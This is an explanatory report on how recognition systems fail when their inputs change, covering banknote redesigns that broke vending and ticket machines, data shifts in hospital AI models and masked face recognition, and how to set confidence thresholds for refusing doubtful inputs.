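The clearest failure at this step happened in Germany, where half of the ticket machines on station platforms rejected the new 5-euro note when the euro area issued it in early May 2013. The Local, an English-language news site, reported that around 3,500 machines were affected. A spokesman for Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, said one of its two ticket machine manufacturers had received the software update late and with defects.

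Thousands of machines failed in the same way because they depended on the same update. A mistake in a recogniser update affects every machine that runs it, unlike a mechanic's mistake in repairing a single machine. Deutsche Bahn's use of two manufacturers probably limited the damage. Late updates also tend to have defects, since an update that arrives just before the launch leaves no time to test it on the machines.

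The Eurosystem, made up of the European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks, changed its preparations for the next launch, that of the new 10-euro note. Besides lending out notes, it set up a partnership programme that gave banks and other firms materials to help them prepare. It also published lists of devices already adapted to the new 5-euro note and promised to do the same for the 10-euro note in early 2014. Owners could look up their models before the launch, and buyers could avoid models that had not been adapted. Daily Sabah (2014) quoted Carl-Ludwig Thiele, a director of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, as saying that "the lessons have been learned". He said this before the launch, so it is not evidence that the 10-euro note caused less trouble.

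Australia's machines had a different fault. The new 5-dollar note has a clear strip down the middle, from top to bottom. According to Aronis, validators treated the strip as the end of the note, failed to recognise the part they had read and returned the note. The same problem affected self-service checkouts and gaming machines.

The error occurred before the machine tried to recognize the note. A machine that draws a note past its sensors needs a rule for deciding where the note ends, and light presumably passes through a clear strip much as it passes through the gap behind a note. The software that came next therefore received only part of the note. Even with an excellent classifier trained on complete images of the new design, the machine would still have returned the note. Passing one real note through a real machine would have revealed the fault, which testing the classifier on stored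 images would have missed.

The Australian case is weak evidence about learned models, because a hand-written rule about where a note ends would produce the same failure, and the news reports do not establish that the validators contained a learned classifier. The German ticket machines are also weak evidence, since Deutsche Bahn described their fault only as a software problem. These launches are better evidence about how organisations prepare for a known change, which a learned model also requires.

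### Installing the update on every machine

The best figures on installation come from Japan, which issued new 1,000-, 5,000- and 10,000-yen notes on 3 July 2024, its first redesign since 2004. The old notes remained valid. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld (2024) gives the Japan Vending Machine Manufacturers Association's estimates of how many machines were ready. *Japan rolls out new banknotes for the first time since 2004* (Yokoyama, 2024) gives slightly different estimates from the finance minister, Shunichi Suzuki.

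| Type of machine | Ready, according to the association | Ready, according to the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Bank cash machines | About 90% | No figure |
| Station ticket machines and cash registers | About 90% | 80–90% |
| Restaurant and parking ticket machines | About 50% | No figure |
| Drink vending machines | Just over 20% | About 30% (all vending machines) |

The country has 2.2 million drink vending machines, so the difference between the 20% and 30% estimates amounts to 220,000 machines. By either estimate, well over a million machines could not take the new notes on the first day.

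Readiness was highest where large organisations own many machines and handle a lot of cash, and lowest where the machines are scattered and each earns little. A bank can send its own engineers to its branches, while the owner of a small restaurant has to order an upgrade from a supplier and wait. An executive at Elcom, a ticket machine company, said that orders had exceeded expectations, the firm was short of components and the work might take until the end of the year. Technical difficulty can hardly explain the difference in readiness, since all the machines had to recognise the same three notes.

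Cost also held owners back. Shintaro Sekiguchi, who runs three ramen shops in Tokyo, spent about 600,000 yen (roughly $3,700 at the time) on their ticket machines and said the expense would not increase sales. Yokoyama mentions that small businesses received no government subsidy for such work.

Bertot (2013), a member of the European Parliament, claimed in a written question to the European Commission, *Problems arising from the introduction of new banknotes*, that many retailers, particularly in Italy, had put off updating their machines for the new 5-euro note. He said that updates could cost hundreds of euros because few specialists could do the work, and that the old note was still valid and very common. He gave no figures for how many retailers had waited, and his question was critical of the new note, but the reasons he described make sense from a retailer's point of view.

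Suppose, using invented numbers, that an update costs €300, customers insert 100 five-euro notes a day, and each refused note loses a sale worth 50 cents in profit. When 2% of the notes are new, the machine refuses two a day and the owner loses €1, so the update would take 300 days to pay for itself. When half are new, the owner loses €25 a day and the update pays for itself in 12 days. The owner does best to wait until the new notes are common, and in the meantime customers bear most of the inconvenience.

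How long the owner can wait depends on how fast the new notes spread. Japan planned to print about 7.5 billion of them by the end of the financial year, to add to the 18.5 billion notes already in circulation. If all the new notes had entered circulation and no old ones had left it, new notes would have made up 29% of the total nine months after the launch. The owner of a machine could therefore have waited past the launch in July, but not until the following spring.

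Old hardware makes the problem worse. Sanford reports around 70,000 machines in Australia. Many needed only new firmware, but Aronis said that validators more than six or seven years old might have to be replaced. The Daily Mail, Sanford's source for the story, estimated that the changes could cost the industry tens of millions of dollars.

This expense was expected to make the next launch easier. The 10-dollar note of 20 September 2017 had the same kind of clear panel, and Jed (2017), in *Reserve Bank Says Australias New 10 Note Will Work In Vending Machine*, quotes Aronis as saying that most operators had already replaced their incompatible hardware. He expected them to need only a firmware update. Jed's article appeared the day before the launch, so this too was a prediction. The Reserve Bank encouraged owners to upgrade, but its governor, Philip Lowe, said the decision was up to each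 business.

A central bank can lend notes, publish lists and set a date, but it does not own most of the machines and often cannot make their owners update them. A developer whose model runs on other people's devices is in the same situation, and old versions may stay in use for months after an update is finished.

### Ukraine's first months with a new denomination

The 2,000-hryvnia note combined most of these difficulties. On 1 June 2026 Ukraine had about 15,750 cash machines and 22,930 payment terminals, where people pay bills or top up accounts with cash. РБК-Україна reported that all of them would need updating.

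The National Bank promised to coordinate the work, and it presented the note early so that the machines would be ready on the first day. On 17 November, more than ten weeks after the launch, 24 Канал's *Не всі термінали приймають нові 2 тисячі гривень* (2026) reported that some terminals still needed reprogramming before they could accept the note. It gave no number, so these could have been a few hundred terminals or a large part of the network.

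A terminal whose software has no class for the note should return it, and the customer can still spend it in a shop or deposit it at a bank counter. The report mentions no terminal that credited a 2,000-hryvnia note as something else.

### Telling users what will not work yet

Since some machines will almost certainly not be ready by the launch date, the last step is to warn the people who use them. Deutsche Bahn did this only after the launch. It said that all the machines would be updated by the end of May 2013, and that passengers who had only the new note should pay on the train. On suburban trains, passengers caught without a ticket would pay only the fare, not the full fine, if they could plausibly show that a machine had refused their money.

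Customers of PrivatBank, a Ukrainian bank, can press a button at the top of a terminal's screen to see which notes that terminal accepts. This is better than a general announcement because machines of the same type may have different software and so accept different notes. It also takes little work, as the terminal only has to display a list that its software already contains.

The Eurosystem planned to send shops leaflets about the new 10-euro note at the end of June 2014, three months before its launch. The leaflets were for people who handle cash, who also have to learn to recognise a new design.

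### People who recognise notes by touch

Blind people often identify banknotes by their size and texture, and a redesign can suddenly make this skill useless. India's old 50-, 100-, 500- and 1,000-rupee notes differed by at least 10 millimetres in length or width, according to TRT World's *Why India's blind people struggle to recognise new banknotes* (2017). The new 500-rupee note measures 150 by 66 millimetres, and the 20-rupee note 147 by 63. A difference of 3 millimetres in length and width is very hard to feel, especially with only one note in hand.

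The overlap is similar to the one between the invented blue 10 and the old 20, and a person who relies on size may hand over 500 rupees instead of 20. The new notes have raised marks, but blind users complained that these wore down quickly. TRT World reported that 8.8 million people could be affected.

The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, described how blind people in Delhi coped in the first weeks. Some measured each note with a ruler, and others took the new notes only from people they knew. Harish Kumar, who works at a candle factory, accepted nothing larger than a 100-rupee note. His rule works like a reject option, because he gave up some transactions to avoid an expensive mistake he could not have noticed. The people interviewed described a fear of being cheated and a loss of independence, but the interviews include no confirmed case of someone mistaking a new 500 for a 20.

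A central bank can prevent some of this trouble by keeping important cues unchanged. Canada's new 20-dollar note is vertical rather than horizontal like the note it replaces, but its raised dots stay in a consistent place and it is still mainly green. *How accessibility helped shape Canada's new $20 note*, an article from CNIB, a Canadian charity for blind people, explains that staff and volunteers with sight loss examined the design at several stages, from early concepts to proof notes that felt much like the finished note. Keeping a familiar cue can also help a machine if its classifier relies on that cue.

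### The American arrangement and the delayed 10-dollar note

The United States has to prepare more machines than any of these countries. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing counts more than 10 million machines worldwide that process US currency, many of them abroad and outside the control of US authorities. The Bureau gives samples of a new design to the Currency Technology Office of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and to equipment manufacturers, who use them to prepare their machines. It describes providing the samples as the final step before full-scale production and issue.

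No one yet knows how well the arrangement will work for the next series, which is to begin with a $10 note called the Catalyst $10. The Bureau has scheduled the $10 for 2026, the $50 for 2028, the $20 for 2030, the $5 for 2032 and the $100 for 2034. Its staff told the American Council of the Blind that they planned to have enough of the new $10 notes ready for distribution by the fourth quarter of 2026, but that the Federal Reserve Board would make the final decision to start production.

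As of early December 2026, the U.S. government does not appear to have unveiled or issued the redesigned 10-dollar note. There were earlier signs of delay. The Federal Reserve wrote in its print order for 2024 that issuing the note in 2026 would require production to start in 2025, and it repeated the 2026 issue date in its order for the following year. By March 2026, however, the U.S. Treasury's *Defendant's Status Report* (2026), a court filing on access to currency for blind people, said only that the note was on schedule for production in 2026. The print order for 2027, which the Federal Reserve (2026) approved on 13 July, is for 173 to 198 million 10-dollar notes and does not mention a new design.

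If the usual notice of six to eight months applies, a note unveiled in December 2026 would enter circulation between June and August 2027. A delay gives machine makers more time, if they know about it and have sample notes. It can also hurt machine owners, who may budget for an upgrade in one year and have spent the money on something else by the next.

The currency readers and apps that blind Americans use will also need updates. The Treasury had distributed about 117,000 handheld readers by March 2026. Its figures from August 2025 show some 147,000 downloads of EyeNote, the Bureau's app for Apple devices, and 57,000 of a similar app for Android phones. The new 10-dollar note will have a raised tactile feature, so blind people will not have to rely on devices alone. But anyone who uses an old reader on the new note could have the same problem as the owner of an old validator, with a greater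 risk of losing money.

### Whether phone apps have misread redesigned notes

Silent failures should happen most easily in phone apps, because they are more likely than validators to consist mainly of a learned classifier. But a brief search of app release notes, user reviews and forums for blind people found no documented case of an app giving a wrong value for a redesigned note.

Release notes confirm that apps need updating when banknotes change. According to the release notes for a recent version, Cash Reader, a paid app that covers almost every country, "now supports the new series of Syrian banknotes", which implies that earlier versions did not. The release notes do not show whether those versions stayed silent when a user held up a new Syrian banknote or identified it as an old one. The *Cash Reader* page on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, promises updates as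 banknotes enter or leave circulation. The app also works offline once the user has downloaded a currency, which is convenient in a shop but means that a phone may keep using an outdated model.

Complaints from users mostly concern notes that an app cannot read. On a mailing list used by blind people, Pete (2021) asked whether anyone had identified the newer plastic British notes, since Microsoft's Seeing AI app "fails me on this". The same week, Cobbler (2021), in *Which is the best app for recognising British banknotes?*, called Seeing AI extremely slow and picky, and said that a note usually had to be flat and in very good condition. Neither reported hearing a wrong value. The redesign may not have caused these problems, since reflections from plastic or a poor camera angle might have the same effect.

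The one systematic comparison of banknote-reading apps is Davert's *Counting Money*, an article for the American Foundation for the Blind. In 2020 he tested EyeNote, Seeing AI, Cash Reader and MCT Money Reader on the same phone, and all four identified every note correctly, usually within about three seconds. But he used the dollars, euros and Danish kroner he had on hand, and did not set out to include designs newer than the apps. He also noticed that the apps were updated at very different rates. Cash Reader had been updated six days earlier, but MCT Money Reader had not been updated for a year, which was one of his reasons for not recommending it.

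The lack of reported misreadings is weak evidence that they are rare. A blind user notices at once when the app announces no value, and may ask for help on a forum. A user who hears a wrong value has no reason to complain unless a cashier or friend points out the mistake, and even then may suspect that person before the app. Evaluating an app is a more reliable way to find such errors than waiting for users to report them. Canada's central bank has evaluated Seeing AI, according to CNIB, but CNIB's article does not indicate whether the evaluation included the new 20-dollar note.

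The record for machines has a similar bias. Nearly all the documented failures at these launches were refusals, which are easy to notice because they produce queues, angry customers and newspaper stories. If a vending machine credited a new note at the wrong value, the first sign might be a small difference between the machine's records and the cash in its box, which the operator would have little reason to publicise. Validators may in fact be much more likely to refuse a new note than to misread it, since most run authenticity checks that an unfamiliar design should fail, but we cannot tell how much more likely from news reports alone.

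On the day of a launch, a developer could find out how an app made before the change handles the new notes. The developer would photograph a few hundred of them as users would, run the last version from before the change on them, and count how often it stays silent, gives the right value or gives a wrong one. No one appears to have published such a test.

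## Changes that nobody announced to the model's owner: cases from medicine and identification

A central bank tells the public when it will issue a new note, but most other changes to a model's inputs come without notice. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, or a manufacturer may adjust how its scanners sharpen an image, without knowing that somebody's model depends on the old version. Many of the best-measured cases come from medicine, because hospitals store both the inputs and the patients' later outcomes, so researchers can work out afterwards how a model would have performed.

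### A new code for the same heart rate

MIMIC-III is a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. Researchers often use it to train models that predict which patients will die. In 2008 the hospital switched to different record-keeping software, which stored every measurement under a new code. The code for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045.

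A model trained to read heart rate from code 211 would get no values from it from then on. This would probably not raise an error, because gaps are normal in such data. Staff order most tests only occasionally, so even after experts merged the old and new codes, 78% of the hourly values were missing.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured the damage in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. The public version of the database shifts each patient's dates at random to protect privacy, so they first had to get permission to use the real years. They trained models on 21,877 intensive-care stays to predict from a patient's first 24 hours whether the patient would die in the unit. They retrained each model every year on all earlier data and tested it on the following year.

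The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the largest drop in AUROC from the first test year to any later year.

| Model | Largest drop with the original codes | Largest drop with codes grouped by experts |
|---|---|---|
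| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network designed for data with gaps) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The experts had sorted the 181 codes by hand into 68 groups, with the old and new codes for heart rate in the same group. This grouping prevented most of the damage for three of the four models. Software that grouped the codes from their descriptions helped only two of the four.

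Even with yearly retraining, the GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of data from the new system, and the other models took longer. A developer who retrains on a fixed schedule could therefore have a poor model for years after a change like this one.

Most researchers shuffle the records before dividing them into training and test sets, which would have hidden the failure by putting data from both systems into each set. Tested this way, the random forest scored 0.82 with the original codes, but it averaged only 0.76 on years outside its training data. With grouped codes, the two figures were almost the same, 0.86 and 0.85.

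All of this is a reconstruction, since no hospital was using these models in 2008. It shows how badly the models would have ranked patients, but not how soon a doctor would have noticed.

### Tissue slides from another hospital

Shuffling also hid differences between hospitals in Camelyon17, a competition to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The competition's training and test sets both contained slides from all five hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, rearranged the slides so that none of the training slides came from the test hospital.

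In this version, a classifier receives a small square of tissue and decides whether its centre contains any tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training squares from three hospitals, 33,560 test squares from the same slides, and 85,054 test squares from the new hospital. Half the squares in each test set contain tumour, so a difference in accuracy between the sets cannot come from a different proportion of tumours.

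For its test set, WILDS uses the hospital whose slides looked most unlike the others, which makes the test hard. It also holds out a second hospital, where performance was significantly different. A good result at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence about the next. Likewise, a banknote recogniser that works on one redesigned note may still fail on others in the series.

### New software in the scanner

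The clearest case of an unannounced change comes from Grampian, in north-east Scotland. Researchers there ran a commercial AI system on stored breast-screening X-rays (mammograms) from 2016 to 2019. The system gave each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommended recalling her for further tests if the score reached a threshold.

Partway through the period, the AI's recall rate roughly tripled, although nobody had altered the AI. It had recommended recalling between 8% and 13% of the women in the months before the jump, and it recommended recalling between 24% and 39% afterwards. The first human reader of the same images recalled fewer than 8% in every month.

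The researchers found the cause because the jump came at a different time on each of four X-ray machines. The technical data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with a software upgrade on that machine. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, describe the upgrade as a change in sharpness barely visible to the human eye. A radiologist would have had little reason to warn anyone about it.

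The upgrade harmed no patients because the AI was not yet in use. The researchers set separate thresholds for the old and new software versions, which lowered the overall recall rate to 13%. In a later evaluation covering the routine screening of 10,889 women, the system raised cancer detection by more than 10%, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

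A similar problem appeared in London in 2023, this time while the AI was running alongside normal screening, with no effect on anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team installed Google's mammography system at 12 sites run by two screening services. They had set its threshold on images from 2016.

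At one service, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. At the other, the AI would have recalled 12.3% and the first reader recalled 5.3%. In the team's earlier test, on 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016, the AI had recalled 6.5% and the first reader 5.5%. The team found the discrepancy when it reviewed the recall rates after about two weeks. With a stricter threshold, the AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second.

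The AI ranked images by risk equally well in the old and new sets, with an AUROC of 0.98 on each. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a change in the images raises every score by the same amount, even though more women then pass the threshold.

Kelly and colleagues did not trace the shift to a single cause. Newer machines may have contributed. In the earlier test, the AI flagged for recall 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

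A shift can also make a model flag too few people. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* describes a simulation with models that predict risk from blood glucose readings. Adding 20 milligrams per decilitre to every reading, as a badly adjusted sensor might, caused no notable drop in AUROC but significantly reduced sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model flags. Changes of 5 milligrams per decilitre had only a mild effect.

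A common remedy for this kind of shift is to set a separate threshold for each type of machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that this cut the number of mammograms an AI flagged by nearly a third across three devices, but radiologists would still have had at least twice as many cases to discuss as under the existing system.

An update can also improve a model's performance. *The impact of updated imaging software* compares how breast cancer models perform on ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness from old and new versions of the same software. Two models did better on data from the new version and a third did worse. Even someone who knows that an update is coming therefore has to test each model to find out how the update will affect it.

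### A renamed scan

At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, a change in wording stopped an algorithm altogether. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports on 17 radiology algorithms that the clinic developed and uses. Routing software reads a short description stored with each scan to decide which algorithms should process the scan.

One of the algorithms maps nerve pathways in the brain from magnetic resonance (MR) images. Its weekly runs dropped to zero because somebody had changed the description of the scans it needed, and the routing software no longer recognised them. The team learned the reason by asking the technologists who operate the MR scanners. While the team updated the routing rules, support staff ran the algorithm by hand when doctors requested it.

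Cook and colleagues noticed the problem in a weekly email that lists the number of runs for each algorithm, so it probably lasted a week or two before they saw it. A total for all the algorithms would have hidden the problem, because the affected algorithm normally accounted for 29 of more than 10,000 weekly runs, and losing them lowered the total by about 0.3%.

The model received no scans, so it gave no wrong answers. As with the Australian vending machines and the clear strip, the fault was in a fixed rule that ran before recognition, so retraining the model would not have fixed it.

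### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 changed the patients that hospitals were treating. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

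| Week, counted from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. By then, the average share of patients with an alert across the 24 hospitals had more than doubled.

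Part of the increase was harmless, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer of the healthier patients. But if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen only to about 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts do not show whether the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have been correct, since the patients who remained were sicker on average. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They say the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be a concept shift, in which the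 same fever now more often had a different cause.

Michigan's decision was reasonable under either explanation. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for a patient with COVID-19.

### Faces behind masks

The images given to face recognition systems changed just as suddenly when people began to wear masks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested one-to-one systems, which compare a new photograph with a stored one and accept the person if the two are similar enough. Such a system can fail loudly by rejecting the right person or silently by accepting an impostor.

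Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 pre-pandemic face recognition algorithms on 6.2 million photographs of about a million people. They drew masks digitally on travellers' border-crossing photographs and compared these with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. The most accurate algorithms, set to accept no more than one impostor in 100,000, wrongly rejected 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people with the largest masks. Some other algorithms wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of people without masks but between 20% and 50% of people with them.

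These failures were easy to notice. Masks even made most algorithms slightly less likely to accept an impostor. But trying again might not help a rejected traveller, who would still be wearing the mask.

By November 2020 developers had begun to adapt. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020) reports the same researchers' tests of 65 newer algorithms. The typical rate of false rejections with masks was about a quarter lower than before, and a few developers had cut theirs up to tenfold. In the best cases, the rate still rose from 0.3–0.5% without masks to 2.4–5% with them.

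The second round also tested a more dangerous case, in which both photographs showed masked faces. This could happen if an airport photographs masked passengers at check-in and again at the gate, then compares the two pictures. Most algorithms accepted 10 to 100 times as many impostors at the same threshold. A system set to accept one impostor in 100,000 would accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Algorithms probably rate two masked faces as more similar because both include a mask, much as the invented blue 10 shares its colour with the old 20.

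Many algorithms also rejected fewer genuine people when both photographs showed a mask than when only one did. An operator who judged the system by the number of complaints would have seen an improvement while security got worse. But two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, accepted impostors at roughly the same rate whether neither, one or both photographs showed a mask. The masks were digital, so error rates with real ones may differ somewhat.

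### Why people noticed some failures and not others

Most of the individual errors in these cases were silent. A false sepsis alert looks like a correct one, and a recommendation to recall a healthy woman looks like a justified recall. People noticed a problem only when there were too many alerts or recalls. Nurses had to respond to the extra alerts, and the London team could compare the AI's recall rate with that of a human reader who had seen the same images. A banknote validator has no second reader to check its decisions, although an operator can count the cash.

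All three systems that were running when the change occurred, at Michigan, in London and at the Mayo Clinic, either flagged too many people or produced nothing. Unlike the glucose models in simulation, none began to miss patients. Such failures may not be rare, because they are harder to notice. A model that misses more patients makes less work for the staff, so nobody has an immediate reason to complain. In British breast screening, women attend every three years, and a cancer that the AI and the human readers all miss may not be found until the next appointment. The record for banknotes is also biased toward failures that people notice quickly.

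How quickly people noticed a problem also depended on whether anyone was checking the relevant figure. The London team noticed in about two weeks because it had planned to review recall rates. At Grampian, the upgraded machines had been producing the altered images for some time before anybody ran the AI on them.

### An inventory of inputs and their suppliers

In nearly every case, somebody outside the model team knew about the change. The hospital in Boston, for example, had bought the new record-keeping software itself. But these people had no list of the models that depended on their work.

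Such an inventory can be a simple table. For each input, the model's owner records who supplies it, which versions of it were used for the training data and the threshold, and who would hear of a change first. The owner also gives suppliers the name of a person to tell about changes. The table below shows what this would have achieved in each case.

| Change | Who knew about it | Would an inventory have caught it? |
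|---|---|---|
| New codes in Boston | The hospital's records and IT staff | Yes. The codes would have been on the list. |
| New scanner software in Grampian | The manufacturer and whoever installed it | Yes, as a reason to test the AI. It could not have predicted the size of the effect. |
| Newer images in London | The screening services | Partly. It would have shown that the threshold rested on seven-year-old images. |
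| Renamed scan at the Mayo Clinic | The MR technologists | Yes, if it listed the description as an input as well as the image. |
| Slides from a new hospital | The hospital's laboratory | Yes. A new hospital is a new supplier. |
| COVID-19 patients | Everyone | No. The inputs kept their names, formats and suppliers. |
| Face masks | Everyone | No. The cameras had not changed. |

The Mayo Clinic's case shows that the list must include things that hardly seem to be inputs, such as a line of text that only the routing software reads. A checklist by Finlayson and colleagues helps to find them. It covers new measuring devices, new systems of diagnostic codes and routine software updates, which can unintentionally change the definition of a variable. They want hospital IT departments to flag every change that affects the data reaching a predictive model, and doctors and nurses to report any that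 IT misses.

Their checklist also includes changes that do not come from a supplier. For example, surgeons' ink marks on the skin can mislead a model that classifies skin conditions, and hospitals may record sepsis more often when insurers pay more for it. An inventory will not reveal these changes, so the owner also has to monitor the incoming data and the model's results.

Keeping the list up to date is harder than drawing it up. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 mammography machines from 28 British medical physics departments. They found seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. Manufacturers stored the settings in different places, sometimes as strings of letters and numbers with no key. Their notes on new versions were sometimes incomplete, and clinics could not always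 go back to the old version if an upgrade caused trouble.

The versions also changed at irregular intervals. Over 14 years, one department's 26 machines from another manufacturer, Hologic, had between two and six versions in use at any time. One version stayed in use for ten years and others for only one or two, so a list compiled by hand once a year would soon be wrong.

Software can do much of this work, because many files already record where they came from. The Mayo Clinic's monitoring system sends an alert when a scan arrives with a new value, such as a new scanner model. This only requires comparing the value with a list of known ones. The same check would have caught the Grampian upgrade on the first day if the list had included the software version.

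An alert of this kind should lead to a test before anyone retrains the model. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue, recommends assessing the impact of every change to scanners, staining or software, and revalidating the model where the assessment justifies it.

For a banknote app, the central bank would be the most obvious supplier on the list, but phone makers belong there too. An update to a phone's camera software could change the sharpness or colour of every photograph the app receives from that phone, and announcements about changes to the currency would not mention it.

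## Setting a rule for refusing doubtful inputs

Some changes will reach the model without warning, even if the owner keeps a careful inventory of inputs. The only evidence of the change is then the input itself. A reject option can turn an otherwise unnoticed error into a returned note or an app that stays silent, but the system will also refuse some inputs that it would have got right.

The usual rule compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold $T$. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, then

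$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{the class with the largest } p_k & \text{if } \max_k p_k > T \\ \text{refusal} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A higher threshold gives fewer wrong answers and more refusals, so the best choice depends on what each of them costs.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a refusal costs $c_r$ and a wrong answer costs $c_e$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average. This is less than the cost of refusing when

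$$p > 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose work on refusal goes back to 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the probability that an answer is correct is above a threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a refusal counts as a fifth as bad as an error. The system should then answer whenever that probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

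Suppose refusing a banknote costs 50 cents and reading a 10 as a 20 costs €10. The threshold is then 0.95. Reading a 5 as a 100 would cost €95, which raises the threshold to about 0.995, so a single threshold for all notes is a compromise. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes separate thresholds for different classes as an alternative, but these need more data. The rarest class in the euro images of Schulte and colleagues had 291 examples. Holding back a tenth gives about 29, far too few to measure an error rate of one in a thousand.

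Chow's rule also assumes that confidence equals the true probability of being right. The invented blue 10, which the classifier called a 20 with a confidence of 0.996, would pass both thresholds. The formula gives an expected loss of about 4 cents, but the answer is wrong, so the actual loss is €10.

Hendrickx and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the threshold from measured errors when the probabilities are only estimates. The developer runs labelled images through the classifier, counts the refusals and wrong answers at each threshold, weights each count by how serious that outcome is, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. If the developer doesn't know how serious each outcome is, they can set a limit on refusals and minimise errors within it, or set a limit on errors and let the classifier answer as often as possible.

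Error rates measured in a test apply only to the kinds of input it included. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish refusing an ambiguous input, such as a note folded so that it could be a 20 or a 50, from refusing a novel one, unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary classifier learns to tell the classes apart, not which images are common, so its confidence is much better for detecting ambiguous inputs than novel ones such as the blue 10, which is not ambiguous to the model.

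### Four thresholds on euro notes

Schulte and colleagues tested a confidence threshold on their 40-class euro classifier, in which the two series of a denomination count as different notes. They built the classifier on Inception-v3, an image network from Google. A line camera in the cash machines recorded each note using both light shining through it and light reflected from it.

The researchers ran the test on a tenth of the genuine notes that the machines' existing software had accepted and a tenth of those it had refused. The accuracy test had left out the refused notes. They also used objects that a machine should return, such as cheques and foreign currency. To find sensible thresholds, they looked at the network's confidence in genuine notes that the existing software had refused but the network identified correctly.

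| Threshold $T$ | Genuine notes refused | Objects other than euro notes accepted | Genuine notes accepted in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9986 | 0.51% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9972 | 0.26% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9932 | 0.12% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9803 | 0.04% | 5 | 3 |

All four thresholds keep refusals below the European Central Bank's limit of 1%. Comparing the last two shows why measured errors are a better guide than Chow's formula. Of the roughly 40,000 genuine notes in the test, about 32 had a confidence between 0.9803 and 0.9932. Three of these were in the wrong class, an error rate of about 9%, although their confidence implied less than 2%. With the invented costs above, accepting these notes would save €16 in refusals and lose €30 in errors. The sample is small, but it supports a threshold of at least 0.9932 rather than the formula's 0.95.

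The zero in the first row is limited evidence because the paper does not state how many foreign objects the researchers tested. With 300 objects, a system that accepts 1% of such objects on average would still have about a 5% chance of accepting none. An accepted cheque, like a misread new note, would probably fail the authenticity checks and be classed as a suspected counterfeit.

The researchers did not withhold a note series from training, which is a more serious gap for anyone expecting a redesign. Every euro note in the test belonged to a class the network had learned, and the unfamiliar objects were things like cheques. A redesigned €20 note looks much more like the old one than a cheque does. The experiment shows that a high threshold can separate familiar notes from quite different objects with little downside, but not that the system would refuse a new design.

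### The 0.99 setting in Seeing AI

To minimise wrong announcements in Microsoft's Seeing AI app, Oviedo and colleagues tuned the currency model to maximise its precision at a confidence of 0.99 or above. Precision is the share of the answers it gives that are right.

Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.99 if a wrong value is 100 times as bad for the user as no answer. That ratio seems about right for someone who can take another photograph in a few seconds but could lose the value of a large note.

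Precision has two weaknesses as a goal. It doesn't measure how often the app stays silent, so a model that almost never reached 0.99 could still score perfectly. It also depends on the images used to measure it, so high precision on the existing versions of a note doesn't guarantee high precision on a later version, which has no class in this model.

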